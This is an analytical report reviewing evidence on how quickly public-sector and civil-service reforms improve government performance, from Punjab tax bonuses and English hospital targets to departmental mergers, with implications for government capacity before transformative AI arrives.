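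The record looks much better when projects are judged individually. *Making Public Sector Reforms Work* (Bunse and Fritz, 2012) reviewed the World Bank's public-sector projects from 2000 to 2010, which included budgeting and tax collection as well as the civil service. About 75% were rated at least "moderately satisfactory". Yet a separate evaluation found progress on public-sector reform in only 47% of the country programmes it reviewed. This is partly because many projects aimed to start a reform, change a law or install a technical system. A project can do that on schedule and earn a good rating while officials carry on as before.

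*Public policy failure* (2023) examined over 400 Bank projects of all kinds that ended between 2016 and 2018 and found that 25% to 50% had failed, depending on the definition. Civil-service reform therefore looks harder than the average Bank project, but not hopeless. For a reform that depends on staff changing how they work, a success rate somewhat below half is a better starting estimate than three-quarters.

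Civil-service projects may have done worse than financial ones partly because of how the Bank chose and prepared them. Many began when a government could not afford its wage bill, so they concentrated on layoffs and salary changes that politicians were unlikely to carry through. Finance ministries, by contrast, often wanted the financial reforms. The Bank also did less than a quarter as much analytical and advisory work on the civil service as on financial management. It had some success where it turned to merit-based recruitment and promotion. In Bangladesh, it supported preparatory work on civil-service reform when no real change was possible, which proved useful once a reform-minded government took office.

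### Why the forms change and the work does not

Pritchett and de Weijer attribute much of this failure to isomorphic mimicry, in which organizations copy the outward form of successful ones without doing the job as well. For example, if nobody judges a police force by how safe the streets are, it can satisfy donors and ministers by having the correct ranks, hiring procedures and equipment. An officer who finds a better way to patrol then has little to gain, because there is no agreed measure to show that it works. Her superiors see only that she has departed from accepted procedure, and colleagues who copy her can no longer defend themselves by saying they followed the rules. A few pilot projects may do well, but they never spread.

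Politics can produce the same result even when people sincerely want better services. Bunse and Fritz argue that governments have good reasons to start reforms, such as winning aid, joining a regional bloc or gaining legitimacy. But reforms hurt governments politically during implementation, and most of the benefits come later. Politicians are unlikely to commit much to a reform that may not produce results before the next election, so many governments let such reforms lapse.

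Long lags delay success and also make failure more likely. If a reform has a 10% chance of being dropped each year (a figure chosen only for illustration), it has a 59% chance of surviving five years and a 35% chance of surviving ten.

### What happened to 131 African reforms

Williams studied 131 attempts to improve the civil services of Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Zambia over roughly three decades. He wanted to explain why some reforms succeed and others fail, but he found surprisingly little difference between them. None achieved all its goals, and almost all achieved some. A reform can miss a goal without failing overall, and Williams declined to score the reforms numerically because an ambitious one can accomplish a lot and still score lower than a modest one.

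The pace of reform was part of the problem. A typical country launched a new reform every 1.3 years and most often had four under way at once. Zambia's 2000 programme was supposed to run for thirteen years in three phases. Its backers were disappointed with the results and ended it in 2005, after the first phase, and a new programme began the following year. A reform that takes ten years to pay off could hardly succeed under these conditions, though another eight years of Zambia's programme might have brought little more.

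Governments were most persistent in trying to tie rewards or sanctions to individual performance, with 34 attempts across the six countries, ten of them in Ghana. Phillips and Williams (2026) report in *Why civil service reform fails (and what actually works)* that none of these attempts established lasting differences in reward between good and bad performers. Two delivered some rewards, but none delivered sanctions based on measured performance.

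Williams and Yecalo-Tecle (2019), in *Civil Service Reform and Performance Management in Ghana and Zambia Since 1990*, use about 60 interviews and government and donor records to trace how these schemes broke down. A clerk and her supervisor were meant to agree targets in January, and her results in December were meant to affect her pay or promotion. In practice, the targets were vague or had little to do with her job. Supervisors gave nearly everyone good marks, so there was no basis for rewarding or punishing anyone.

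Officials nonetheless told the researchers that discussing their duties and setting targets helped them do their jobs better. The threat of penalties made them less willing to have those conversations honestly. Williams and Yecalo-Tecle conclude that governments might get more from appraisal if they stopped trying to attach incentives to it. The evidence for the benefit comes from staff describing their own work, so it is weaker than a measured change in results.

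Even a well-run reform could be too small to matter much. Ghana and Zambia both set up funds that paid for quick improvements proposed by ministries. Zambia's became known for buying cars, and an internal review found that only 15 of 38 projects had an observable effect on services. Ghana's managers were far stricter. They approved only one of the first five applications and ran workshops to improve the rest. One grant bought the passport office a generator to keep it working through power cuts. But the fund could support only about ten projects a year, and about seventy organisations had improvement plans waiting. One review concluded that overall performance had improved little.

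These disappointments do not have a single political cause. Williams compared the reforms' start and end dates with election dates and found no clear pattern. Politicians resisted mainly job cuts and mergers of ministries, and several reforms survived a change of government. Donors don't explain the failures either, since fewer than a quarter of the reforms corresponded to donor projects. Williams also notes that research on OECD countries, most of them rich, describes similar shortfalls. His findings on why reforms fall short probably apply better to rich countries than Pritchett and de Weijer's estimates of how long improvement takes do.

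### Small improvements instead of large reforms

Williams concludes that governments have been wrong to treat reform as a project, with a name, a budget, a special team and an end date. Staff can see that the project will end, so they wait for things to return to normal. Its managers need something to report by the deadline, which encourages them to pass laws and issue policies instead of changing behaviour. If the project depends on one energetic leader, it may also end when that leader moves on.

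Phillips and Williams describe an alternative in which improvement is a permanent part of everyone's job. Teams find problems in their own work, try small changes and pass on the problems they can't solve. Early successes make larger changes credible. Many of these changes cost nothing, and new formal rules are a last resort. Williams also argues that rules can only control work an outsider can check. An auditor can verify that a clerk answered a letter within ten days, but not that she spotted a problem early or helped another department without being asked.

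If small changes work, their benefits arrive sooner than those of a large reform. Suppose a large reform raises performance by 20% in its tenth year and does nothing before then, while small changes raise it by 2% a year. The small changes produce a 6% gain after three years and 22% after ten, so a government that needs some improvement soon would prefer them. The 2% is invented, however, and the real figure could be close to zero.

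Williams's evidence is much stronger on what has failed than on what would work better. He studied reforms that applied across a civil service, so his 131 cases do not include a comparison group of organisations that improved steadily on their own. Some of his examples are encouraging. Kenya kept using its Rapid Results Initiatives, short campaigns aimed at a specific improvement, through successive waves of reform, and Senegal has made sustained progress in moving services online since the 1990s. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group found that modest first steps can succeed in part and prepare the way for later ones, but that the full benefits eventually require broad, substantial improvement, including in the civil service. Ghana's fund suggests that it is hard to get from a few good projects to improvement on that scale.

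Some problems also need a formal rule. A postal clerk in the 1880s could not have protected herself from an election-year dismissal by improving how her team sorted mail. Where the main obstacle is a politician's power over jobs, waiting for small improvements to build trust before passing a law could delay the reform that would help most.

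## Which reforms have improved performance within about three years?

Bonuses for tax collectors, waiting-time limits for hospitals and a training course for ministry officials have all improved results within about three years. In each case, researchers compared the places or people the reform reached with others it did not.

### Bonuses for Pakistani tax collectors

In *Tax Farming Redux*, Khan, Khwaja and Olken tested bonuses across the whole urban property tax department of Punjab, Pakistan. The department divides its territory into 482 areas, each with an inspector, a clerk and a constable. The economists picked 218 areas at random. For two fiscal years, each team there shared a bonus averaging 30% of the revenue it collected above a benchmark predicted from past collections. Many staff at least doubled their salaries.

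By the end of the second year, revenue was about 10% higher in the bonus circles than in the others. Khan and colleagues also describe this as a 46% higher growth rate, which is easy to misread as 46% more revenue. Together, the figures imply that revenue grew over the two years by roughly 22% in the ordinary circles and about 35% in the bonus circles.

The bonus came in three versions. The first paid for revenue alone and raised revenue by about 16% in the second year. The second also adjusted the payment for taxpayer satisfaction and the accuracy of the circle's property assessments, and it raised revenue by about 8%. The third let the tax department reward a much wider list of criteria and use its own judgement about overall performance. Its gain of about 4% was too small to distinguish from zero. It did no better on anything else the economists could measure, and taxpayers in those circles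 rated the department's quality lower than taxpayers in circles with no bonus did.

The extra revenue came with more bribery. Punjab taxes rented homes ten times as heavily as owner-occupied ones, so a landlord could save a lot by bribing an inspector to record a rented home as owner-occupied. Once inspectors could earn a bonus for recording the truth, they wanted larger bribes to give it up. A few owners of valuable properties stopped bribing and paid the full tax, which accounts for the gain in revenue. Most owners paid no more tax than before, but they reported that the going bribe had risen by about a third and that people paid bribes more often.

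Whether this counts as better performance depends on how much the government needs the money. The revenue-only version returned 35–51% on its cost, and taxpayers' average satisfaction did not fall. But the result could reasonably disappoint a provincial government that wanted an honest tax office.

The two-year figures describe what collectors did while they could earn a bonus. An owner whose property is now recorded at its true value might keep paying the higher tax after the bonuses stop, but inspectors would have less reason to look for other under-taxed properties. The reform also probably took longer than two years to produce results, since Khan and colleagues thank a long list of Punjab officials for supporting the project over "many years".

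### Waiting-time limits in English hospitals

In 2000, a patient in the English National Health Service (NHS) could wait up to 18 months for planned treatment such as a hip replacement. The government lowered the limit to 15 months in 2002, 12 months in 2003, nine in 2004 and six in 2005, according to the Office of Health Economics' *You Don't Always Get What You Want*. The government also gave hospitals star ratings and imposed strong sanctions on managers of poorly performing hospitals, an approach that became known as "targets and terror".

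Scotland had the same kind of health service but did not adopt the regime. *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compared changes after 2001 in the share of people on each country's waiting list who had waited more than six, nine and twelve months. Long waits became less common in England relative to Scotland. The estimates differ between published and unpublished figures, but the direction is the same in both.

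A hospital could game a target like this by treating someone who is about to reach the limit before someone who needs the operation more, or by neglecting work that nobody counts. Propper, Sutton and colleagues looked for this in *Incentives and targets in hospital care* (2010) and found no apparent decline in other aspects of patient care. That is reassuring, though broad measures of care could miss changes in the order in which hospitals treated people.

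The first visible effect probably came within three years, since the regime began to take effect soon after 2001. But the government kept lowering the limit on waits until it reached 18 weeks in 2008. Ministers had to keep up the pressure for most of a decade to reach that limit, and we can't tell from the early results how long the shorter waits would have lasted if ministers had stopped.

### Training ministry officials in Ghana

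Azulai, Rasul and colleagues studied work closer to policymaking than tax collection or hip replacements are. They designed a training module to encourage mid-level officials in Ghana's central government to find better ways of working. The civil service made the module part of its standard training for a year and randomised who received it. *Can training improve organizational culture?* (2020) reports that both workplace culture and performance had improved 6 to 18 months after the course.

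All of the improvement came from training officials individually. Training everyone in a unit together had no effect. This is surprising, since colleagues share a culture, and a team might find it easier to change its habits than one person returning from a course. Because the result depends so heavily on the format, it is hard to rely on in another country until someone replicates it. But the course was cheap and simple enough to run across a whole civil service, so another government could afford to test it.

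An effect that is still present 6 to 18 months after a course is more than initial enthusiasm, but it may not be permanent. In Serra's research on ethics training for Ghana's traffic police, records from some districts suggest that officers behaved differently on the road in the short run, but Serra concludes that lasting change would probably need regular refreshers and support from the police service.

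### Better managers

Italy's social security agency rotates managers between offices. *Managers and Productivity in the Public Sector* (Fenizia, 2022) compares how much work the same office got through under different managers. Replacing an average manager with one better than roughly five in six (one standard deviation above average) raised the office's productivity by 10%.

The gain came mainly from older workers retiring when a more productive manager took over. An office that handles the same claims with fewer people is more productive, but claimants don't necessarily get their pensions any sooner. The speed of the improvement also depends on how many staff are old enough to retire, so the same manager might achieve much less in an office where nobody is over 50.

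No government has enough good managers to improve every office quickly, but it can reassign the ones it has. Fenizia calculates that output would rise if the agency sent its better managers to its largest and most productive offices, which would require no new recruits or laws.

Public purchasing also depends heavily on who does the work. *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness* (Best, Hjort and Szakonyi, 2023) analysed 16 million purchases by Russian public bodies and attributed 39% of the variation in prices for near-identical items to the individual officials and organisations doing the buying. This suggests that better buyers could bring large gains, but the study did not test a staffing reform, so it can't show how long one would take. The study also found that a rule favouring domestic suppliers substantially improved purchasing, but only where the officials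 applying it were ineffective, so a policy that helps one government may not help another.

Governments can also lose good managers quickly. Italy capped top public salaries in 2014. According to *Salary Caps for Public Managers and Public Sector Performance* (Di Porto, Dustmann and colleagues, 2025), managers affected by the cap became 10 percentage points more likely to move to the private sector, and the most productive were especially likely to leave. The paper estimates that the cap reduced public management productivity by about 2% and saved 0.1% of public employment costs.

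Middle managers may matter most in the short run. *Labor Misallocation and Public Sector Performance* examined fire departments where managers retired and their replacements arrived late. A rise of 10 percentage points in the retirement rate of middle managers made interventions 2.8% longer, because crews spent more time at the scene. Retirements at the top had no clear effect on the length of interventions. A government that wants better results soon should therefore worry at least as much about vacant team-leader posts as about who runs the department.

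### A school programme that changed nothing

In 2014 the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh launched a programme to improve the management of its public schools. External inspectors assessed each school, which then received an improvement plan based on their findings. Officials followed up regularly, and software made the assessments and progress visible throughout the education system.

Muralidharan and Singh, in *Improving Public Sector Management at Scale?*, tested a school improvement programme in an experiment with about 5,800 schools, about 1,900 of which took part (1,774 by their later count). The programme did not improve how the schools worked or how much pupils learned. An experiment of this size would probably have detected any improvement worth paying for. The state expanded the programme anyway because people believed it was succeeding, according to India Development Review's *Why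 an ineffective school improvement programme was scaled up*.

The programme consisted of practices that education experts recommend around the world, so a government with no comparison group would have had little reason to doubt it. Reports of quick success therefore deserve some scepticism when they come from governments that have only their own records to go on. Inspections and plans are easy to document, and isomorphic mimicry produces the same kind of documents.

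### Faster hiring

A government short of AI specialists might try to hire faster, and the American experience suggests that a determined effort can shorten hiring times within a year. The average time to hire a federal employee fell from roughly 180 days to just over 100 in about a year, against a goal of 80, according to Federal News Network's *Hiring times down, but still not fast enough* (2011).

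The government has made almost no progress since. The average hiring time was 101.2 days in fiscal year 2023, a day longer than the year before and four days longer than in 2021 (FEDmanager, *Dashboard Gives Insight into Federal Government Hiring Timelines*). It was still 101 days in fiscal year 2024, the baseline in OPM's *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals* (2026), and the target for 2026 and 2027 is again 80 days.

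The Federation of American Scientists (2024) divides the 101 days into 55 from the request to hire until a candidate accepts and 46 from then until that person starts work. Even if a candidate accepted on the first day, the agency would still wait more than six weeks for them to start. Technical posts can take slightly longer. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, took an average of 105.4 days to fill IT management posts in fiscal year 2024, partly because it sometimes held several rounds of interviews. GAO's inspector general warned that good candidates might take another job while they waited, according to FedScoop's *IT hiring at GAO lags watchdog’s own timeframes, OIG finds*.

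Hiring faster adds little directly to the work government gets done. If new recruits replace 5–10% of staff each year, filling every vacancy 21 days sooner adds only about 0.3–0.6% to total working time. Speed matters more to a new team that can't start without its first ten specialists, or to an agency that keeps losing its preferred candidates to technology companies.

Hiring the right people may matter more than hiring them three weeks earlier. The Federation of American Scientists found that nine in ten open competitions for federal jobs relied only on a résumé check and applicants' ratings of their own skills. In fiscal year 2023, 33,802 federal employees quit with less than a year's service. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* lists skills-based hiring and a shorter process among the aims of the Merit Hiring Plan,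 which the Trump administration issued in May 2025. OPM wants the share of positions filled through proper tests of competence to rise from about 20% in 2024 to 100% in 2027. Testing every applicant takes time, so this goal could conflict with the aim of a shorter process.

Building a new team takes longer than filling one post. In late 2025, the Trump administration announced its US Tech Force, which aims to bring about 1,000 engineers into government for two years each. The first recruit started work in May 2026, according to WTOP News' *OPM chief touts hiring push after 300,000 worker departures last year* (2026). That recruit's term would end in May 2028, though recruits may ask to stay on. FedScoop's *Two-year Tech Force stints are aimed at young people’s approach to work* reports that some observers doubt two-year terms will have a lasting effect. A short-lived effect would matter less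 to a government that expects its hardest AI decisions before 2028.

### What the quick successes have in common

The bonuses in Punjab and the hospital targets in England have three things in common. Both changed what existing staff did, so nobody had to wait for retirements. The staff's output was easy to count. Senior politicians or officials backed the reforms strongly enough to pay large bonuses or punish hospital managers.

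These features don't guarantee success. The school programme in Madhya Pradesh failed even though it worked through existing staff, researchers could test what pupils had learned, and the state government liked it enough to expand it. Its inspections, plans and follow-up visits gave teachers no obvious reason to teach differently. In Punjab and England, people gained or lost something depending on the measured results. Punjab's tax department paid the rewards it promised, while the appraisal schemes in Ghana and Zambia delivered hardly any of their promised rewards and penalties.

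A reform also doesn't need all three features to improve performance. Ghana's training course had no bonus, and ministry work is hard to count. The Italian offices improved mainly because some of the existing staff left.

The pattern also partly reflects which reforms researchers can study, since an experiment needs official support and countable output. None of these researchers varied the strength of political backing while keeping everything else the same. Propper and colleagues suggest that targets may work where people broadly agree that performance has to improve. That seems plausible for hospital waits of 18 months, but one country's experience can't establish it.

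### Does this carry over to AI policy?

Much of the work that AI may require of governments has no measure of success equivalent to tax revenue. An official who decides whether new models are safe to release could finish many assessments by skimming them. Finding out whether she was right might take years, and even then an unsafe model might have caused no harm by luck. Her department could instead reward good judgement more broadly, but the Punjab experiment suggests that this would work less well. The least successful version of its bonus tried roughly that, and the gain shrank as the criteria became wider and more subjective. One experiment can't show whether this was because supervisors judged badly or because staff couldn't see what would earn them the money, but either problem would be at least as bad in an AI policy team.

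Some parts of the job are easier to measure. An office that receives reports of AI incidents could set a one-day limit for first assessments and publish how often it meets that limit. Given the hospital evidence, it is reasonable to expect improvement within a year or two if missing the limit has consequences. An independent reviewer would also need to reopen a sample of cases, because the easiest way to meet the limit is to decide that nothing serious has happened.

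Incident response also has something in common with firefighting. If the fire department results apply, an AI incident team would slow down when experienced leaders left without prompt replacement. That is a reason to fill those posts early and to be careful with pay limits. Di Porto and colleagues studied managers in general, and AI specialists can probably find well-paid private work more easily than most of them.

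Ghana's training course is the most relevant evidence for the judgement itself. *Ideas Generation in Hierarchical Bureaucracies*, a later study by Fornasari, Rasul and colleagues covering all of Ghana's civil-service ministries, found strongly hierarchical workplaces in which junior officials felt unable to raise new ideas. A similar reluctance to speak up would be dangerous in an AI regulator, where the person who notices a gap in a developer's test results may well be a junior analyst with recent technical training. Training and better managers could plausibly help within a year or two, at little cost.

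But the officials in Ghana also blamed a lack of resources and problems across the whole civil service, which no course can fix. In a ministry where juniors already speak freely, the same training might achieve little. No study here measured whether officials made better decisions about a hard technical question, the improvement an AI regulator would most want. A government could reasonably expect faster processing of AI work within three years of starting, but counting on better judgement by then would be riskier.

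### How long each reform took

The table below includes the slower reforms from American history and poorer countries for comparison. Most of the times in it are measured from the start of the reform, so the full wait for a payoff would be longer.

| Reform | Time to first effect on results | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bonuses based on tax revenue (Punjab) | Within two years | Strong for revenue, from a randomised experiment across a province, but bribes rose too |
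| Bonuses based on broad, partly subjective criteria (Punjab) | No clear effect in two years | Moderate, from one version of the bonus in the same experiment |
| Waiting-time limits with sanctions (English hospitals) | Probably within three years | Fairly strong on direction, weaker on size |
| Individual training for officials (Ghana) | 6–18 months after the course | Moderate, from one randomised experiment in which team training had no effect |
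| Better office managers (Italy) | Unclear, because it depends on retirements | Strong that managers matter, weak on speed |
| Inspections and improvement plans (schools in Madhya Pradesh) | No effect found | Strong, from a very large randomised experiment |
| Faster hiring (US federal government) | Hiring times fell within about a year, but any effect on results is unknown | Weak, from averages with no comparison group |
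| Hiring by exam that ended election-year dismissals (US post offices, 1883 and 1893) | Within eight years | Fairly strong on direction, imprecise on size |
| Hiring by exam with many exempt posts (US Customs Service, 1883) | No effect found in ten years | Moderate, since the study could have missed a modest gain |
| Reform of a whole civil service (mostly poorer countries) | At least three to five years, and well over a decade to take root | Weak, from practitioners' judgement |

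## Do reforms make government work worse before it gets better?

Reforms that rearrange departments or replace many staff at once often make performance worse at first. In the British and American cases below, the disruption lasted from several months to several years. How severe it was is much less certain, because governments seldom measure performance closely enough to tell.

### A merger in the middle of an epidemic

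In June 2001, during an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, Tony Blair merged Britain's agriculture ministry with the environment divisions of another department to form the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra). Officials had three days to prepare. According to the Institute for Government's *Making and breaking Whitehall departments* (2010), which draws on interviews with senior civil servants, they needed six to nine months to begin sorting out computers, personnel systems and buildings, and more than two years to get the department working as a whole. One official recalled that Defra was "sort of in chaotic shambles" for most of 2001. The agriculture staff were among the worst paid in Whitehall and their new colleagues among the best paid, which led to strikes that lost 16,201 working days.

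A government could face the same problem if an AI crisis arrived while it was reorganising the department responsible. But the merger didn't cause all of the chaos, because the epidemic had already exhausted the agriculture staff. The old ministry's slow response to the epidemic was also one reason for the merger. Defra got through the epidemic and contained later outbreaks quickly, so the merger may have helped it manage later crises even if it made the first one harder.

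### How much work a merger costs

The Institute for Government put the cost of creating Defra at £31 million. About a third of this was lost work, which nobody measured. Using cautious figures from private-sector mergers, the researchers assumed that a fifth of the staff would do 20% less work for ten months. That is 4% of the department's work over that period, or about 3.3% of a year's output. *IfG reveals £15m cost of setting up new departments* (Johnstone, 2019) describes a 2019 report in which the Institute used the same assumption again. The assumption is a reasonable guess, but the 2019 report doesn't add any evidence for it.

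Dunleavy and Carrera measured productivity at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which Blair created in the same month by combining benefits offices with job centres. They divided the department's output by everything it spent on staff, equipment and contractors. Productivity was already falling before the merger, and it fell especially sharply in 2001–2002. It began to recover in 2004–2005 and was almost back to its 1999 level by 2008.

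The merger can't explain all of that decline. The department also introduced a complicated new pension benefit and moved much of its work to call centres, which by 2005 were failing to answer half of all calls. Still, the merger was one of the best-prepared in recent British history, with local trials and a committee that spent years planning it. If productivity there took about seven years to recover, the Institute's assumption of ten months looks optimistic for a large merger.

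Even so, the Institute concluded in 2019 that the DWP merger had "stood the test of time". Productivity measures how cheaply the department handles claims, whereas the merger was meant to get more people into work. DWP officials argue that their job centres helped hold down unemployment in the recession that began in 2008. Dunleavy and Carrera consider that claim unresolved.

### Homeland Security after two decades

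The US Department of Homeland Security opened in March 2003, combining 22 agencies that had about 170,000 employees in total. GAO's *Results-Oriented Cultures* (2003) warned that successful transformations of large organisations often take at least five to seven years, and that productivity falls immediately after a merger. GAO based these claims on a forum of experienced managers and on research into companies, so they are closer to rules of thumb than estimates.

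Four years later, GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (2007) found some progress in every area of the department's work. But the department still had no comprehensive strategy for its transformation and had not integrated its management systems. Currie (2025), in *Department of Homeland Security*, told Congress that the department's computer systems and financial management had been on GAO's list of high-risk areas since 2003. The department still had 459 GAO recommendations to carry out.

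Auditors look for faults, however, and a department with poor accounts might still be good at stopping attacks. Nobody can observe how well the 22 agencies would have done if they had stayed separate. GAO's findings are good evidence that integration can take more than two decades, but we can't tell from them whether performance fell in the meantime, or by how much.

### Britain reorganises its AI department

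In July 2026 the new British prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had been responsible for AI since 2023. AI strategy and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, moved to the Cabinet Office. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) says that a new AI taskforce at the centre of government will drive the government's overall strategy, and that technology belongs with the economic and public services it supports. The minister for AI now attends cabinet.

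Dunlop, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, argues that DSIT had only just got through the upheaval of its creation. It had struggled at first to influence other departments. DSIT's break-up also separates the minister from the Government Digital Service, which builds online services and now sits in the culture department. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, reports that experts were divided.

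Ian Hogarth, who chairs the AI Security Institute, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* Industry estimates suggest that the reorganisation could set work back six months. In January, the outgoing science secretary said Britain had two years to secure a foothold in AI. If she was right, about eighteen months were left in July, and the reorganisation could use up a third of them. Neither the six-month estimate nor the two-year deadline rests on much published evidence, and closer access to the prime minister could save time later.

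Whether the new structure is better or worse, Britain has paid for two reorganisations in just over three years. If DSIT took two years to settle, as Defra did, the government had little more than a year of the benefit. Similarly, Canada's prime minister split the foreign affairs and trade department in two in December 2003. Parliament rejected the legislation for the split in 2005, and the government reunited the department in 2006.

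### When new politicians replace the staff

The best evidence on the harm from turnover comes from Brazil, where a new mayor can replace many municipal employees. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) compares municipalities where a challenger's party narrowly won with those where it narrowly lost. Luck largely decides close elections, so the two groups should otherwise be similar.

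Where the party in power changed, the share of new municipal employees was 11 percentage points higher, according to an earlier version of the study, *Political Turnover and Bureaucratic Disruption*. The new mayors made these appointments within their first few months. Test scores in municipal schools were 0.05–0.08 standard deviations lower, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 47th or 48th. Scores did not change in other local schools, which the mayor did not control. Gallegos (2023), in *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services*, reproduced the main results.

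A local economic slump is unlikely to explain the fall, because some schools were unaffected. But a new mayor might also change school policies or budgets, so we can't be sure that staff turnover caused all of it. The fall was fairly small, but no reform came with it that could make up for it later. The result also fits the evidence from American post offices, where errors fell once election-year dismissals stopped.

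### The American cuts of 2025 and 2026

About 300,000 of the US federal government's roughly 2.4 million employees left in 2025, according to WTOP News. Some would have left anyway, but many others accepted an offer to resign and stay on the payroll until September. The administration argued that the government had become too large and expensive, and that fewer people could do the essential work. Critics expected worse services and a loss of expertise.

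Headcounts can't settle this dispute. If an agency loses 12% of its staff and its output falls by 5%, output per employee rises by 8%. The administration could fairly call that a gain in efficiency, but the public still gets less from the agency. The savings also appear in the budget at once, while the effects of losing experienced staff may not show up until something unusual happens.

The administration is also removing the usual protections against dismissal from staff who work on policy. An executive order in January 2025 revived the plan, and OPM finalised the rule in February 2026, expecting it to cover about 50,000 posts, or 2% of the workforce. OPM argues that the protections make it too hard to remove people who perform badly or obstruct an elected president's policies. The posts are still meant to be career jobs filled on merit, and the rule forbids patronage. Federal unions and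 other critics fear that officials who are easy to dismiss will stop giving unwelcome advice, and that a future president could use the rule to fill the posts with supporters.

The evidence from Brazilian schools and American post offices doesn't settle who is right, because teachers and postal clerks don't advise politicians. But it suggests that any damage would be greatest soon after a change of administration. If new presidents use the power to replace policy staff, the disruption will recur with each change, starting in early 2029. If an AI crisis came that year, many of the relevant officials could be new to their jobs.

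Recently hired AI specialists were especially exposed to the cuts because, in February 2025, agencies dismissed thousands of employees who were still on probation, usually in their first year or two. The Biden administration had recruited more than 200 AI specialists by mid-2024, and many of them would still have been on probation. The Trump administration argued that probation is a trial period and that agencies should keep only the people they most need. Critics said agencies had dismissed people without considering their individual work, and courts ordered agencies to reinstate many of the employees, at least temporarily. It is unclear how many AI specialists left for good.

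The government has since tried to rebuild through the Tech Force, which is meant to be much larger than the earlier drive, but its first recruit started work fifteen months after the dismissals. A team of ten that waited that long to replace four people would lose as much work as the full team does in six months, even if the replacements were fully effective on their first day.

### When a reform has repaid its cost

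Suppose a reform lowers performance by 10% for two years and then raises it by 5% permanently. The table shows the effect as a percentage of a normal year's performance.

| Year | Effect that year | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | −10 |
| 2 | −10 | −20 |
| 3 | +5 | −15 |
| 4 | +5 | −10 |
| 5 | +5 | −5 |
| 6 | +5 | 0 |
| 7 | +5 | +5 |

The reform has repaid its cumulative loss only at the end of year six. More generally, if a loss of *c* percent lasts *d* years and a gain of *g* percent begins after *s* years:

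break-even time = *s* + (*c* × *d*) ÷ *g*

A reform that causes a 10% loss for two years, followed by a 5% gain, would break even after 2 + (10 × 2) ÷ 5 = 6 years. The Institute for Government assumes a loss only a sixth as large. With that loss, and the gain still starting after two years, the reform would break even after about two years and eight months. If the loss were 10% for two years but the gain took five years to arrive, the low end of GAO's rule of thumb, breaking even would take nine years.

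Reversing the reform is worse still. If a new government undoes it after year three, and this disrupts work as much as the original change did, the country loses another 20 points on top of the 15 already lost. By the end of year five, it has lost about a third of a year's performance, and its government works no better than before the reform.

The running total is the right measure for steady work such as paying benefits. If only the government's performance on the day of a crisis matters, the reform does harm only in the first two years. By year three, the government performs 5% better than it would have without the reform, even though the gains have not yet made up for the earlier losses. Because the loss is twice as large as the gain, the reform helps on average if the chance that the crisis falls in the first two years is below one in three.

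This calculation assumes that a 10% drop in performance does twice as much harm as a 5% rise does good. If a slightly slower response would let an incident get out of control, the early loss could matter far more. AI may also bring several years of difficult decisions instead of one crisis, and a government would then need to consider both its performance at any given time and the total gains and losses since the reform began.

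### Which reforms are risky if AI arrives soon

The riskiest reforms are those that merge or split the departments handling AI, or push out many of their experienced staff. The average loss of productivity across a department may be small, but it could fall mostly on the staff who work on AI. The Institute assumes that a fifth of the staff lose 20% of their productivity. If that fifth includes the AI team, the team is 20% less productive, while the department as a whole loses only 4%.

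A government can reduce the risk by leaving the AI team's managers, pay and computer systems alone while it reorganises the rest of the department. It could also avoid the reorganisation. Johnstone reports that the Institute suggests joint offices or joint ministers as other ways to connect related policies. These may achieve less than a full merger, but they are easier to undo.

Changes to training, targets or bonuses look safer. In Punjab and Ghana, performance had improved within two years, so any early drop was probably short. Filling vacant AI posts is safer still, unless the recruits come from another team that needs them just as much.

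The risk also depends on the starting point. A government whose AI team works well has a lot to lose from moving it, even to a better place, but a government with no such team, or one that nobody listens to, has much less to lose. Blair's case for abolishing the agriculture ministry was stronger because it had handled two crises badly.

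## How likely is a reform to pay off before transformative AI arrives?

A reform that takes ten years to pay off has roughly a one-in-three chance of doing so before transformative AI arrives, if we give equal weight to a short, a medium and a long AI timeline. The chance is about 62% for a three-year reform and 22% for a twenty-year one. These figures are imprecise because well-informed forecasters give dates more than twenty years apart. They are also predicting different things.

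### What the forecasters are predicting

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a research group known for its scenario *AI 2027*. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, gave two members' median dates for an Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030.

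By November the group expected more capable AI, and expected it sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive during 2027. This is AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The group changed its mind because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI had caused most of the acceleration. METR would not be surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that these would change the main conclusion.

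About 1,900 people on the forecasting website Metaculus have predicted when the first general AI system will appear (Anthony 2020, *When will the first general AI system be devised*). In late October 2026, their median was November 2030, with a 25% chance by March 2028 and a 75% chance by October 2036. A year earlier, the median was June 2033. According to Manifold's copy of the question, a system must meet several criteria to qualify, including reliably passing a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it as a machine. The Metaculus median for a "weakly general" system is September 2027, so the choice of definition alone moves the date by about three years.

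In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives a later median date, 2038, for a more demanding milestone. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval runs from three to 100 years away.

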